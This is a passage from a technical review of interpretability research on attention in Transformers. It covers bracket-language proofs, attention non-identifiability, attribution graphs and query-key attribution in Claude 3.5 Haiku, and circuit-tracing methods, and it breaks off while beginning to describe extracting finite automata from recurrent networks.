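A bracket language, or Dyck language, consists of strings in which every opening bracket has a closing partner of the same type and the pairs are properly nested. With round and square brackets, "[()]" belongs to the language and "([)]" does not. The depth at any point is the number of brackets still open, so in "([]" it goes from 1 to 2 and back to 1. Clauses nest inside sentences in a similar way, but rarely more than three deep, so *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) studies bracket languages with a maximum depth.

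A person would parse such a string with a stack, which is a pile of the brackets still open. Each opening bracket goes on top, and each closing bracket removes the top one, which must be of the same type. After "([]", only "(" is left, so the next bracket can be ")" or a new opening bracket, but not "]".

In the attention pattern that corresponds to a stack, each closing bracket attends to the last bracket still open. In "([])", for example, "]" attends to "(". *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang, 2020) reported this pattern in two-layer Transformers with four heads per layer. The paper called a model compatible with a stack if at least one head gave its largest weight to the correct bracket at every closing bracket that left others open. Models given a special marker at the start of each string were fully compatible at the lengths they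 had trained on. Yao and colleagues then proved that two layers are enough to work this way. The first computes each bracket's depth, and the second uses the depths to find the last open bracket.

Models without the start marker had almost zero compatibility on strings with two bracket types, yet their accuracy at lengths of 40 to 50 was nearly perfect. At lengths of 76 to 100, they got 15% right, compared with 93% for models with the marker. Adding the marker produced both the readable pattern and the better accuracy on longer strings, so the comparison doesn't show that readability prevented errors.

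### Why matched brackets must cancel

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked what a two-layer Transformer must do to predict brackets perfectly in sequences of any length. They called a method "myopic" if it examines one part of a model in isolation, such as a single attention pattern. They assumed a "minimal" first layer, whose output at each position depends only on the bracket's type and depth, and asked what the second layer's attention could then look like.

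Their proof resembles the pumping lemma, a standard argument about formal languages that repeats part of a string many times. It starts with a string that ends in a closing bracket and still has an unclosed bracket, then inserts many matched pairs before the end. The correct prediction stays the same because closed pairs no longer matter. The first layer's vectors for the original brackets also stay the same because their types and depths have not changed. Each inserted pair adds the same vector s to the second layer's attention output, so β insertions change it from v to v + βs. This formula omits softmax's division by the total, which doesn't matter because the model then rescales the result to length 1.

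Suppose that v is (1, 0) when the last open bracket is round and (0, 1) when it is square, and that s is (0.1, 0.1). The example uses invented numbers and ignores the subtraction of an average that accompanies the rescaling.

| Pairs inserted | Output if "(" is open | Output if "[" is open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 10 | (0.894, 0.447) | (0.447, 0.894) |
| 1,000 | (0.711, 0.704) | (0.704, 0.711) |

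As the number of pairs grows, the two outputs become indistinguishable, even though one string needs ")" and the other "]". They stay distinguishable at every length only if s is zero, which means that the two brackets of a pair cancel each other out.

A token's contribution is e to the power of its attention score, times its value vector. For the pair to cancel, the two value vectors must point in opposite directions, and the difference between the two scores must exactly offset the difference in their lengths. The value vectors don't depend on which bracket comes last, so the difference between the scores can't either. This is the balance condition:

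(e_open − e_close)ᵀ M (e_last − e′_last) = 0.

Here e_open and e_close are the first layer's vectors for a matched pair, and e_last and e′_last are its vectors for any two closing brackets that could end the string. M combines the second layer's query and key tables. The condition restricts the attention pattern very little. For example, an opening bracket can get twice the weight of its partner if the partner's value vector is twice as long.

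### Perfect prediction with uniform attention

Uniform attention, which gives every position the same weight, also satisfies the condition. Wen and colleagues proved that a model with uniform attention in both layers can handle brackets of limited depth in strings of any length. In the simplified version below, the string is "([]" after a start marker. The four numbers in each value vector stand for round brackets at depth 1, square at depth 1, round at depth 2 and square at depth 2. A closing bracket gets the negative of the vector of its matching opening bracket.

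| Token | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.25 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| ( | 0.25 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0, 0) |
| [ | 0.25 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0.25) |
| ] | 0.25 | (0, 0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 0, −0.25) |

The square brackets cancel, and the sum is (0.25, 0, 0, 0), or (1, 0, 0, 0) after rescaling. The feed-forward part, which also receives the last bracket's type and depth, can then determine that a round bracket is open at depth 1 and that the only permitted closing bracket is ")". For "[[]" the attention weights are the same, but the sum is (0, 0.25, 0, 0) and the permitted closing bracket is "]". An observer who sees only the attention patterns could not tell the two cases apart.

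The first layer can also find the depth with uniform attention. It counts each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1, which gives an average of 0.25 over the four tokens here. The start marker separately contributes 0.25, and dividing the bracket average by this contribution gives a depth of 1. Without the marker, a string and the same string written twice, such as "(" and "((", would have the same average. When Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed at uniform, accuracy exceeded 99%.

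### Near-perfect models and single weight matrices

Real models are never perfect, so Wen and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If a model trained on strings of length N has a small enough error, a matched pair's leftover contribution, relative to the output for a short reference string, is at most a constant divided by N, so longer training strings require closer cancellation.

But the error has to be extremely small, because the proof requires accurate predictions even on the rarest strings. With two bracket types, a maximum depth of 4 and equal chances of opening and closing, the shortest length the theorem covers is 33, and the average squared error must be below 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. No real training run would reach an error that low, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that trained models are nearly balanced.

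Another theorem in the same work concerns weight matrices, the tables of numbers that a model learns. Take a large Transformer with random weights and four times as many layers as some target model. With high probability, pruning alone, which means setting some of the weights to zero, can make the large model closely imitate the target. Half of its layers then imitate the target, while the other half, which can be at any depth, pass their input on almost unchanged.

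One can therefore choose any single matrix in the large model and prune the model in two ways, so that the two pruned models have an identical copy of that matrix but imitate different targets. Inspecting that matrix alone cannot show what the whole model computes. The theorem shows only that such pairs of models exist, not how often training produces them.

### What the assumptions exclude

The balance theorem covers two-layer models that have a minimal first layer and minimise squared error. Language models normally minimise cross-entropy instead. With cross-entropy, a perfect bracket model would need infinitely large weights to give forbidden brackets a probability of exactly zero. Wen and colleagues argue that their conclusion extends to larger models, which can contain the same two-layer solution and leave the other layers idle. This means that unreadable solutions exist in larger models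 too, but it does not show that every larger model must be balanced.

The minimal first layer also rules out some readable patterns. In "[][()", both "[" brackets have the same type and depth, so they have the same vector and must receive the same attention weight. The second layer therefore can't give more weight to the one that is still open, as a strictly stack-like pattern would. Models with an ordinary first layer are a fairer test of whether such patterns emerge.

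The theorem also depends on the order of operations. It covers a layer that adds a position's own vector after rescaling the attention output. The standard GPT layer that Wen and colleagues compare it with adds the vector before rescaling. In that standard layer, a balanced model's attention output shrinks towards zero as the string grows, and perfect prediction at every length is impossible except in a special case. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this, and their proof that a perfect model can have uniform attention does not apply to the standard layer.

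### What trained models learn

Unreadable solutions matter in practice because training can find them. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum nesting depth of 4. All the models chose the correct closing bracket at least 97% of the time on strings like those in training. Most of the models' attention patterns were not stack-like, and the patterns changed with the random seed, the learning rate and the position encoding.

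The measure of variation is the sum of squared differences between two models' attention weights on the same string. The table gives averages over 40 random starting points.

| Model | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Ordinary first layer, positions encoded | 2.20 |
| Ordinary first layer, no position encoding | 2.27 |
| Minimal first layer | 0.24 |
| Randomly generated patterns | 2.85 |

The attention patterns of ordinary models differed from one another almost as much as random patterns do. Those of models with a minimal first layer, the kind the theorem describes, were much more alike. The range of patterns the theorem allows is therefore a poor guide to how much trained models will vary. Most patterns from models with a minimal first layer were still not stack-like, so being more alike did not make them readable.

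These results do not directly contradict Ebrahimi and colleagues, whose models had four heads per layer and counted as compatible if any one head behaved like a stack. With only one head per layer, that head has to do all of the layer's attention, and no other head can show a readable pattern.

An attention pattern can also be readable but irrelevant to the task. Wen and colleagues trained other models to copy bracket strings, and some heads put almost all their attention weight on closing brackets. This pattern looks meaningful but does not help with copying, which a model can do by passing each token along its own residual stream.

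The bracket-matching models were less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. During training, Wen and colleagues then placed up to four nested pairs in front of a string and penalised the model if its predictions for the original string changed. The penalty reduced the imbalance and improved accuracy on long strings. With complete strings, less balanced models also tended to be less accurate. This correlation disappeared with incomplete strings, although the penalty still helped.

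This is evidence that illegibility did not cause these errors. The penalty targeted a specific fault, the influence of closed brackets on later predictions, and did not encourage a stack-like pattern. A model with perfectly uniform attention could fully satisfy it. But finding the fault required understanding how the model works, which is consistent with opacity making errors harder to repair without causing them.

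### Different weights, identical output

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved that when a text is long enough, a head's output does not uniquely determine its attention weights. They call such weights not identifiable. This result concerns a single head on a single text, whereas the bracket proofs compare different models.

For one position, the output is aT, where a is the row of attention weights and T has one row for each token's transformed value vector. In BERT, each head's value vectors have 64 numbers, so at most 64 rows of T can be independent and any others are combinations of them. If the text has more than 64 tokens, there are changes ã to the weights for which ãT = 0, and then

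(a + ã)T = aT.

The new weights must still add up to 1, so the changes must add up to 0, which removes one degree of freedom. The new weights also can't be negative, but softmax makes every original weight positive, so small enough changes keep them positive. With n tokens and value vectors of length d, there are therefore at least n − d − 1 independent ways to change the weights without changing the output. For 512 tokens in BERT, that is 447.

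The same thing happens on a small scale with three tokens whose values are the single numbers 0, 1 and 2:

| | Weight on value 0 | Weight on value 1 | Weight on value 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Alternative | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The middle token goes from the largest weight to the smallest, and nothing after this head could detect the difference.

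Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting the part of the attention weights that has no effect to get "effective attention". In BERT, effective and raw attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and their correlation fell as texts grew longer. The large weights on separator markers in the middle layers disappeared from effective attention, which fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that these markers contribute little.

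The main objection is that a head cannot produce every possible table of weights. Its scores are products of queries and keys, so with keys of length 64 the full table of scores has a rank of at most 64. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, constructed 1,000 alternative tables for each of a sample of film reviews with 66 to 128 tokens. Every alternative needed scores of a higher rank than the head could produce. So the proof by Brunner and colleagues does not establish that the head could have produced different weights with the same output. But a random search can't rule out that possibility, and Bhardwaj and colleagues still consider the weights prone to being non-unique.

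They also built a version with longer value vectors, which made the weights identifiable for texts of up to about 380 tokens. This version and the ordinary design each classified 88.8% of film reviews correctly at their best key lengths. Like the penalty that Tutek and Šnajder applied to recurrent classifiers, this change removed one obstacle to interpretation but had little effect on the number of errors.

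In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) tried to repair effective attention, whose weights can be negative and so cannot be read as shares. Their "efficient attention" keeps the total at 1, and they offer a proof that its weights are never negative. The three-token example contradicts this. If the original weights are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their method gives about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. The output is still 0.03, but a share of −15% has no obvious meaning. In their experiments, replacing one set of efficient weights with another changed the predictions, which supports the more limited claim that this part of attention affects the output.

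An observer can still see a model's actual attention weights when they are non-identifiable. But some of the differences the observer sees, including which token has the largest weight, may not affect the head's output.

### Whole circuits

Wen and colleagues say explicitly that their result does not cover analysis of whole circuits, the connected components that carry out a computation. They explain a model this way in their own proof. Checking the balance condition requires examining the first layer's vectors together with the second layer's queries and keys. This check establishes why closed brackets stop mattering, which no single attention pattern reveals.

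However, circuit analysis does not guarantee a unique answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks without attention that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Multiple explanations can therefore arise even without attention.

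### Is the same true of recurrent networks?

A comparable result has long been known for linear recurrent networks. In the small network from the first section, the state after "herself" was (2, 2). Another network, with its weights adjusted to match, could store the sum and difference of these numbers, (4, 0), and produce the same outputs. As Albertini and Sontag explain in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, any invertible linear change of the state works, so the individual numbers in a linear state have no fixed meaning.

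Nearly the opposite has been proved for simple nonlinear recurrent networks. Apart from exceptional cases, two such networks that give the same outputs for every possible input must have the same number of units and the same weights, except that the units may be in a different order and some signs may be reversed. Albertini and Sontag extended this to networks that work in discrete steps, as language models do, in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*. But their equations do not include the gates of an LSTM. Giving the same outputs for every input is also a much stricter condition than solving the same task, since two networks can both predict brackets correctly and still differ on other inputs.

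Recurrent networks that solve the same task can also differ internally. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found qualitatively different solutions for each task it studied, and showed that the starting weights can determine which one a network learns. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found several internal structures that produced the same behaviour. Both results are experimental, and neither proves a counterpart to the balance theorem. The theorem is evidence against reading attention patterns in isolation, but it gives no reason to think a recurrent state would be easier to read.

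## Tracing attention heads inside large trained models

An attention pattern shows where a head attended, but not why, or what it did with the information there. To find out, researchers examine the vectors that produce the pattern and follow the head's output into later layers. They first did this in Transformers with one or two layers, and have since extended it to commercial models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

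### Where a head looks and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues divide each head into two circuits. The query-key circuit determines where the head attends, and the output-value circuit determines what it copies from there. If xᵢ is the running vector at the position that receives information (the query position) and xⱼ is the vector at a position that supplies it (the key position), then

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K,

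output(i) = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, with W_OV = W_O W_V.

W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O are the head's tables for queries, keys, values and outputs, and αᵢⱼ is the attention weight. In "Mary hurt herself", the query-key circuit gave "Mary" its weight of 0.665, and the output-value circuit determined which vector the head copied from "Mary".

Induction heads are the best-known example of the two circuits at work. An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text: if A was followed by B, and A appears again, the head makes B more likely. Take the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which calls for "Sally". A small Transformer can complete it with two heads in different layers:

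1. At "Sally", a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it and records in the residual stream that this token was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head produces a query that matches this record, so the position of "Sally" gets a high score.
3. The induction head's output-value circuit copies "Sally", which makes "Sally" more likely as the next word.

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers. Heads in their one-layer models also did a lot of copying (10 of 12 heads in one model, by a statistical measure), but their attention could not depend on which word had come before the one they copied. They attended to words that would be plausible after the current one.

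The earlier head in this example changes the later head's keys. It could also change the queries, which would again affect where the later head attends, or the values, which would affect what it copies.

### Attribution graphs and frozen attention

Large models also have feed-forward layers, whose neurons are hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate these layers using features that people can often understand. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, but only about a hundred are active for any one token.

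They used the features to draw attribution graphs, which show how a model got from one prompt to its output. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible outputs, plus "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The strength of each link is the source feature's activation times a weight, and the links into a feature add up to its total input. If two links contribute 1.5 and 0.5, for example, the first accounts for three quarters of the input. One graph shows a model completing "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Separate paths lead from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters.

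Contributions add up this neatly only if the attention weights are constant. In the real model, changing a feature can also change the queries and keys, and therefore the weights. Ameisen and colleagues therefore recorded the attention patterns for each prompt and froze them, as Elhage and colleagues had done with smaller models. The resulting graphs show what information moved between positions, but not why the heads moved it.

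For some prompts this leaves out the main step. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the Aunt Sally prompt, the graph linked the earlier "Sally" directly to the output "Sally" and did not show that the model had matched the two occurrences of "Aunt". When the model was asked which year the Second World War ended, with the options 1776 (A), 1945 (B) and 1865 (C), the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model picked that option. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in such cases.

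The graphs also describe an imitation of the model. When the researchers replaced the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer research model with their largest transcoder, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's for 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest prompts by using only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. For any single prompt, error nodes make up the difference so that the output matches exactly, but the imitation may still reach that output in a different way. The graphs' estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. The estimates were much less accurate for effects many layers later. A path in a graph is therefore a hypothesis that researchers still have to test by intervention.

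### Expanding an attention score

In July 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a way to explain the attention patterns themselves. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write the running vector at each position as a sum of features plus a remainder:

xᵢ = Σₘ aₘuₘ + rᵢ and xⱼ = Σₙ bₙuₙ + rⱼ.

Here uₘ and uₙ are feature directions, aₘ and bₙ are their activations, and the remainders rᵢ and rⱼ contain a constant term and the reconstruction error. Multiplying out the score gives

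score(i, j) = ΣₘΣₙ aₘbₙ(uₘᵀ W_QK uₙ) + terms containing rᵢ or rⱼ.

Each product pairs one feature at the query position with one at the key position, and shows how much that pair raises or lowers the score. This is called query-key attribution. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already examined how single features contribute to attention this way, but connected the results less fully to attribution graphs.

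The table breaks an invented score for attention from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" into its terms. Activations are in brackets, and "strength" is the value of uₘᵀ W_QK uₙ.

| At "Aunt" (query) | At "Sally" (key) | Product of activations | Strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of aunt or uncle (2) | Name of aunt or uncle (3) | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Name of aunt or uncle (2) | First name (1) | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
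| Constant term (1) | Name of aunt or uncle (3) | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Constant term (1) | First name (1) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Terms with reconstruction error | | | | −0.1 |
| Total | | | | 4.0 |

Suppose the only other position is "visiting", with a score of 1. Softmax then gives "Sally" a weight of 0.95. Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key side lowers the score for "Sally" from 4 to 0.7 and its weight to 0.43. A real score has many more terms. With a hundred active features at each position, one head's score for one pair of positions has 10,000 products, so researchers sort them by size and read the largest.

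To find which heads to examine, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributes to each link between two features in neighbouring layers. A head's contribution depends on its attention weight and on how strongly its output-value circuit turns one feature into the other. To avoid tracing chains of heads through many layers, they replace the transcoder with sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild the residual stream at each layer from a few active features. The drawback is that links through the feed-forward layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question.

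### Testing the explanations

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended to any name, and especially to the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the aunt-or-uncle features from "Sally", but only where these heads compared queries with keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The intervention did not alter the information being copied, so the model must have stopped predicting "Sally" because of a change in where the heads attended.

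To get this result, the researchers had to alter roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, another in a later layer compensates by starting to attend to it. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many, which fits this explanation. If they are right, removing a head may have little effect even if the model normally relies on it and no other head was doing the same job beforehand.

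A single behaviour may also be spread over several heads from the start. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues compared two imitations of an attention layer. One let each feature move through a combination of heads, and the other restricted each feature to a single head. To reach the same accuracy, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features. They call this work preliminary, and in 2026 Anthropic researchers still had no confirmed example of a real language model spreading a specific behaviour over heads in this way.

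For the multiple-choice question, query-key attribution revealed the step missing from the earlier graph. The relevant heads tend to attend to whatever carries a "correct answer" feature, and they do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues weakened this feature on option B and, in some runs, added it to A or C. They report that the results confirmed the mechanism. It is less clear how the model identified 1945 as correct. Features for the year and for the end of the war seem to be involved, but error nodes hid the links between them.

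They also studied how the model checks a statement. It answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the colour was correct, and another group when it was wrong. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No", although the prompt still said "yellow".

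Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The same heads helped to check "18 + 5 = 23", apparently by recognising that 18 and 23 are 5 apart. Such a check could make reasoning brittle by accepting a wrong answer that has the right property. They did not test whether this happens. If it does, the cause would be a shortcut that people can see in the model's internals.

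### One head, several jobs

A head's behaviour on one prompt is a poor guide to its behaviour on others. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a tool for examining a head across many texts. The tool shows where the head attends, groups its queries, keys and outputs by similarity, and breaks individual attention scores into contributions from pairs of features.

One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku performs a looser kind of induction on poetry. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" in an earlier line. Its query-key circuit matches a feature for the vowel sound at the end of the current line with a feature for a line break after the same sound. Its output-value circuit then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would.

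Another head had three unrelated jobs. Researchers had previously studied it because it helps the model track line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed that it also connects the pieces of split words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two parts of years, such as "1" and "776". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed a separate cluster for each job, and the three jobs covered most of the examples Luger and colleagues examined.

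When the researchers tried each year from 1000 to 1999 in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The tokenizer splits all these years in the same way, and the feature pairs had suggested that the head handled all of them. Even in this relatively clear case, neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had revealed this limit.

The head that selects multiple-choice answers was harder to describe. None of the texts that activated it most contained a multiple-choice question, and its queries, keys and outputs formed a continuous cloud with no clusters. Its output-value circuit always copied content from the position the head attended to. Its query-key circuit seemed to match content the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to use such content. This content included answers to multiple-choice questions, labels for positive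 or negative text, and speakers in a dialogue.

Different features were active in each of these cases, so the head might have one general job or several similar ones. Luger and colleagues found that its key table brings the "correct answer" feature close to other features for relevant content, although these features point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream. Their best guess is that the head has a single job, but they are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and their description is too vague to show clearly whether a new example contradicts it.

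### Why a head attended to the word "a"

Another head in the same model often attends between places and people. Tests with invented sentences suggested that it picks out unrelated names, although it had first seemed to pick out related ones. In a list of European countries that also included Zambia, it attended from "Europe" to "Zambia". Luger and colleagues then generated 185 sentences that each named five cities and said all were in the same country, although one was not. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

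The head's queries and keys explain this result. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. After the averages were subtracted, the similarity between a country's query and the keys of its own cities averaged −0.47, compared with 0.01 for foreign cities. In the residual stream, the similarity between countries and their own cities was 0.17, so the head's query and key tables reverse the sign. The country's own cities therefore get low scores, which leaves more of the attention for the city that does not belong.

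In ordinary texts, the pattern was less clear. One passage about a trip to Zambia mentioned Ivory Coast, and at "Ivory" the head put a weight of 0.87 on the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". That word has nothing to do with either country, but query-key attribution showed that the most important pair was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a".

The Zambian feature came from a head in an earlier layer. That head attended from "a" to Chikumbuso, the name of a Zambian charity mentioned earlier in the passage, and wrote Zambian features into the residual stream at "a". The later head read those features as part of the key, so it was responding to a mismatch between Ivory Coast and Zambia even though its attention weight was on "a".

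| Name in place of "Ivory Coast" | Weight on "a" |
|---|---|
| None (original text) | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |

The replacements support this account, because the weight almost disappeared when the name matched Zambia. But the median weight also fell to 0.27 for other countries, so a mismatch with Zambia cannot fully explain the original 0.87. The evidence for the earlier head's role is weaker, because Luger and colleagues identified it by its attention and the features it writes. It would be more conclusive to remove those features and see the later head's attention fall. They think the rule about places describes only part of what the head does, since some of its examples have no odd one out and others do not involve places.

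Anyone can now look for similar cases in publicly available models. In June 2026, Lin and Chanin announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that the website Neuronpedia had made the tool available for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. The pages show each head's behaviour, but people still have to interpret it.

### Finding the directions that matter

Query-key attribution depends on a separately trained network to supply the features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid this by comparing keys that match a query in one chosen respect with keys that do not. They multiply each query by each key to form a table of products, average the tables for each group, and subtract:

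ΔC = average of qkᵀ for matching keys − average of qkᵀ for other keys.

If the two groups are otherwise alike, the remaining difference reflects the chosen property. A standard decomposition of ΔC then gives the few directions in the queries and keys that encode that property.

The researchers first tested the method on small attention heads trained on artificial data, where they knew the correct answer. It found the right number of directions when the head had enough dimensions to keep the properties apart. Exchanging two keys' values along all these directions moved the attention from one position to the other, while doing so along random directions had a much smaller effect. When a head had too few dimensions, it represented the properties in overlapping directions, and the method no longer found the right number.

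They then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B. Some heads in these models pick out items of a requested category, such as the fruits in a mixed list. Exchanging the values along just five directions in such a head moved much of its attention from items of one category to another. It did not move all of the attention, so the head must also use something the method missed.

Other heads retrieve an item's location. Given a text that places nine objects in labelled boxes, they find the box with the jam partly by the word "jam" and partly by where the jam comes in the order of objects. Intervening on the directions that represent these two properties moved most of the attention to a different box. In one example, Lee and colleagues split the attention scores into a word part, an order part and an unexplained remainder. Some of the order part favoured one wrong box, and some of the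 word part favoured another. This competition is easy to miss in the attention weights, and seeing it could help to locate retrieval errors. The method's main limitation is that researchers have to decide in advance which properties to look for.

### Tracing circuits through queries and keys

Two other methods from 2026 trace whole circuits without training a second network. Researchers usually test such methods on sentences like "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, John handed a bottle to", which should continue with "Mary". An earlier study used interventions to identify 26 heads that GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, uses for this task.

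In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) start from one attention weight and split the head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions. They measure what each earlier head or feed-forward layer contributed along each direction, then remove the most important contributions until the attention weight falls below a threshold. They repeat this for the heads that made those contributions, which gives a circuit for the prompt.

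The circuits overlapped substantially with those researchers had found by intervention, and removing the selected contributions often affected the model's performance. The method also produced much smaller circuits than its predecessor. In Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, circuits for the Mary-and-John task averaged 215 links, down from 7,086.

A small circuit can still be hard to read. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each contribution, then tested whether the description distinguished texts where the contribution was strong from random texts. The share of contributions that passed this test was 63% in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The researchers call these interpretations suggestive because the descriptions were written and judged by a language model.

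*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) traces an output back through the queries, keys and values of each head in a single run of the model. For each of three known connections in the GPT-2 circuit, the method found the expected type of head in at least 95% of traces. It also credited the correct name more than any other token in 97 of 100 prompts. When only the keys were traced, this fell to 21 prompts, so an explanation that follows only one of a head's inputs can miss a lot.

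The correct name also received the most credit on every prompt in four Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. But Chen and colleagues tested their method only on this task, whose circuit was already known in GPT-2. Success there does not guarantee that the method would find an unknown circuit.

### Different circuits for similar prompts

Even for one simple task, a model may use different circuits for different sentences. Franco and colleagues compared prompts in which the correct name comes first, as in the Mary-and-John example, with prompts in which it comes second. GPT-2 small used a distinct group of circuits for each type. When the correct name came second, the model marked it as the second item in a pair. When it came first, the model relied on more general cues about parallel structure. The same head copied the name in both cases but received different information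 about where to find it.

In Pythia-160M, smaller changes in wording also led to different circuits. This suggests one way reasoning could be brittle, since a rewording that looks equivalent to a reader may trigger a different, less reliable mechanism. But Franco and colleagues traced only prompts that the models completed correctly, so their results do not show that changing circuits causes errors.

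### Competition and missing features

Expanding a score does not fully explain the attention weight, because softmax makes each weight depend on the scores of all positions. In the invented example, "Sally" had a score of 4 and a weight of 0.95. If the text contained another name with a score of 4, the weight of "Sally" would fall to 0.49 even though its own score stayed the same. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of other positions, but have no automatic way to find the important competitors. Franco and colleagues' method accounts for this competition by recalculating the softmax after each removal.

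In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) found such competition in GPT-2 small. They described the features in each head's output with simple rules, for example that a feature is active when "then" follows an earlier "If". Another feature normally responded to "com" after "://" in a web address, but "twitter" drew attention away and suppressed it. Of the texts that contained the pattern for a rule, 5–25% also contained a distracting feature of this kind. The more distracting words the researchers added to the start of a text, the weaker the response became. They tested this only in the first layer. In later layers, the rules generally predicted the features less well.

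Reconstruction error is a more basic problem, because no method can explain an output using features it has failed to find. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the letters and capitals in a request for malware and gave it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace the refusal back to the words that caused it. They note that transcoders are likely to work poorly on such unusual text. These tools may therefore be least informative on unusual inputs, where brittle reasoning often appears.

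The published examples also favour cases that are easier to explain. For their main attribution graphs, Ameisen and colleagues chose behaviours in which attention was not the crucial step. Luger and colleagues often start with heads that have extreme values on some measure, because these are more likely to be interpretable. Lee and colleagues studied only box-finding heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time. Such choices make sense when developing a method, but they don't show what share of a model's heads the method could explain. Most of the traced outputs were also correct, so the studies cannot show whether heads that are harder to explain are more likely to cause errors.

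## Are recurrent models easier to inspect?

Recurrent models are easier to inspect if researchers can learn more about them than about Transformers using the same methods. People who call recurrent models more readable often treat three different comparisons as one: a tiny recurrent network from the 1990s against a large modern Transformer, a modern recurrent model against a Transformer of the same size, and the recurrent layers of a hybrid model against its attention layers.

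### Small networks and finite automata

Researchers have successfully inspected recurrent networks for decades. Barez and colleagues trace this work back to Elman, who in 1991 followed the state of a simple recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. In 2015 and 2016, Karpathy, Li and their colleagues examined individual neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, line length, brackets or negation, although nobody had trained the networks to have such neurons. But Transformers also contain units that researchers can interpret, such as an attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps track line width. Interpreting a few units also does not explain the rest of a network.

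Giles and colleagues in 1992, and Omlin and Giles in 1996, went further and turned recurrent networks into finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for which state follows each input symbol. The idea is easiest to see in an invented network that reads strings of the letters a and b and reports whether the number of a's is even. Its state is a single number between 0 and 1. One way to extract the automaton has four steps:

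1. Run the network on many strings and record its state after every letter.
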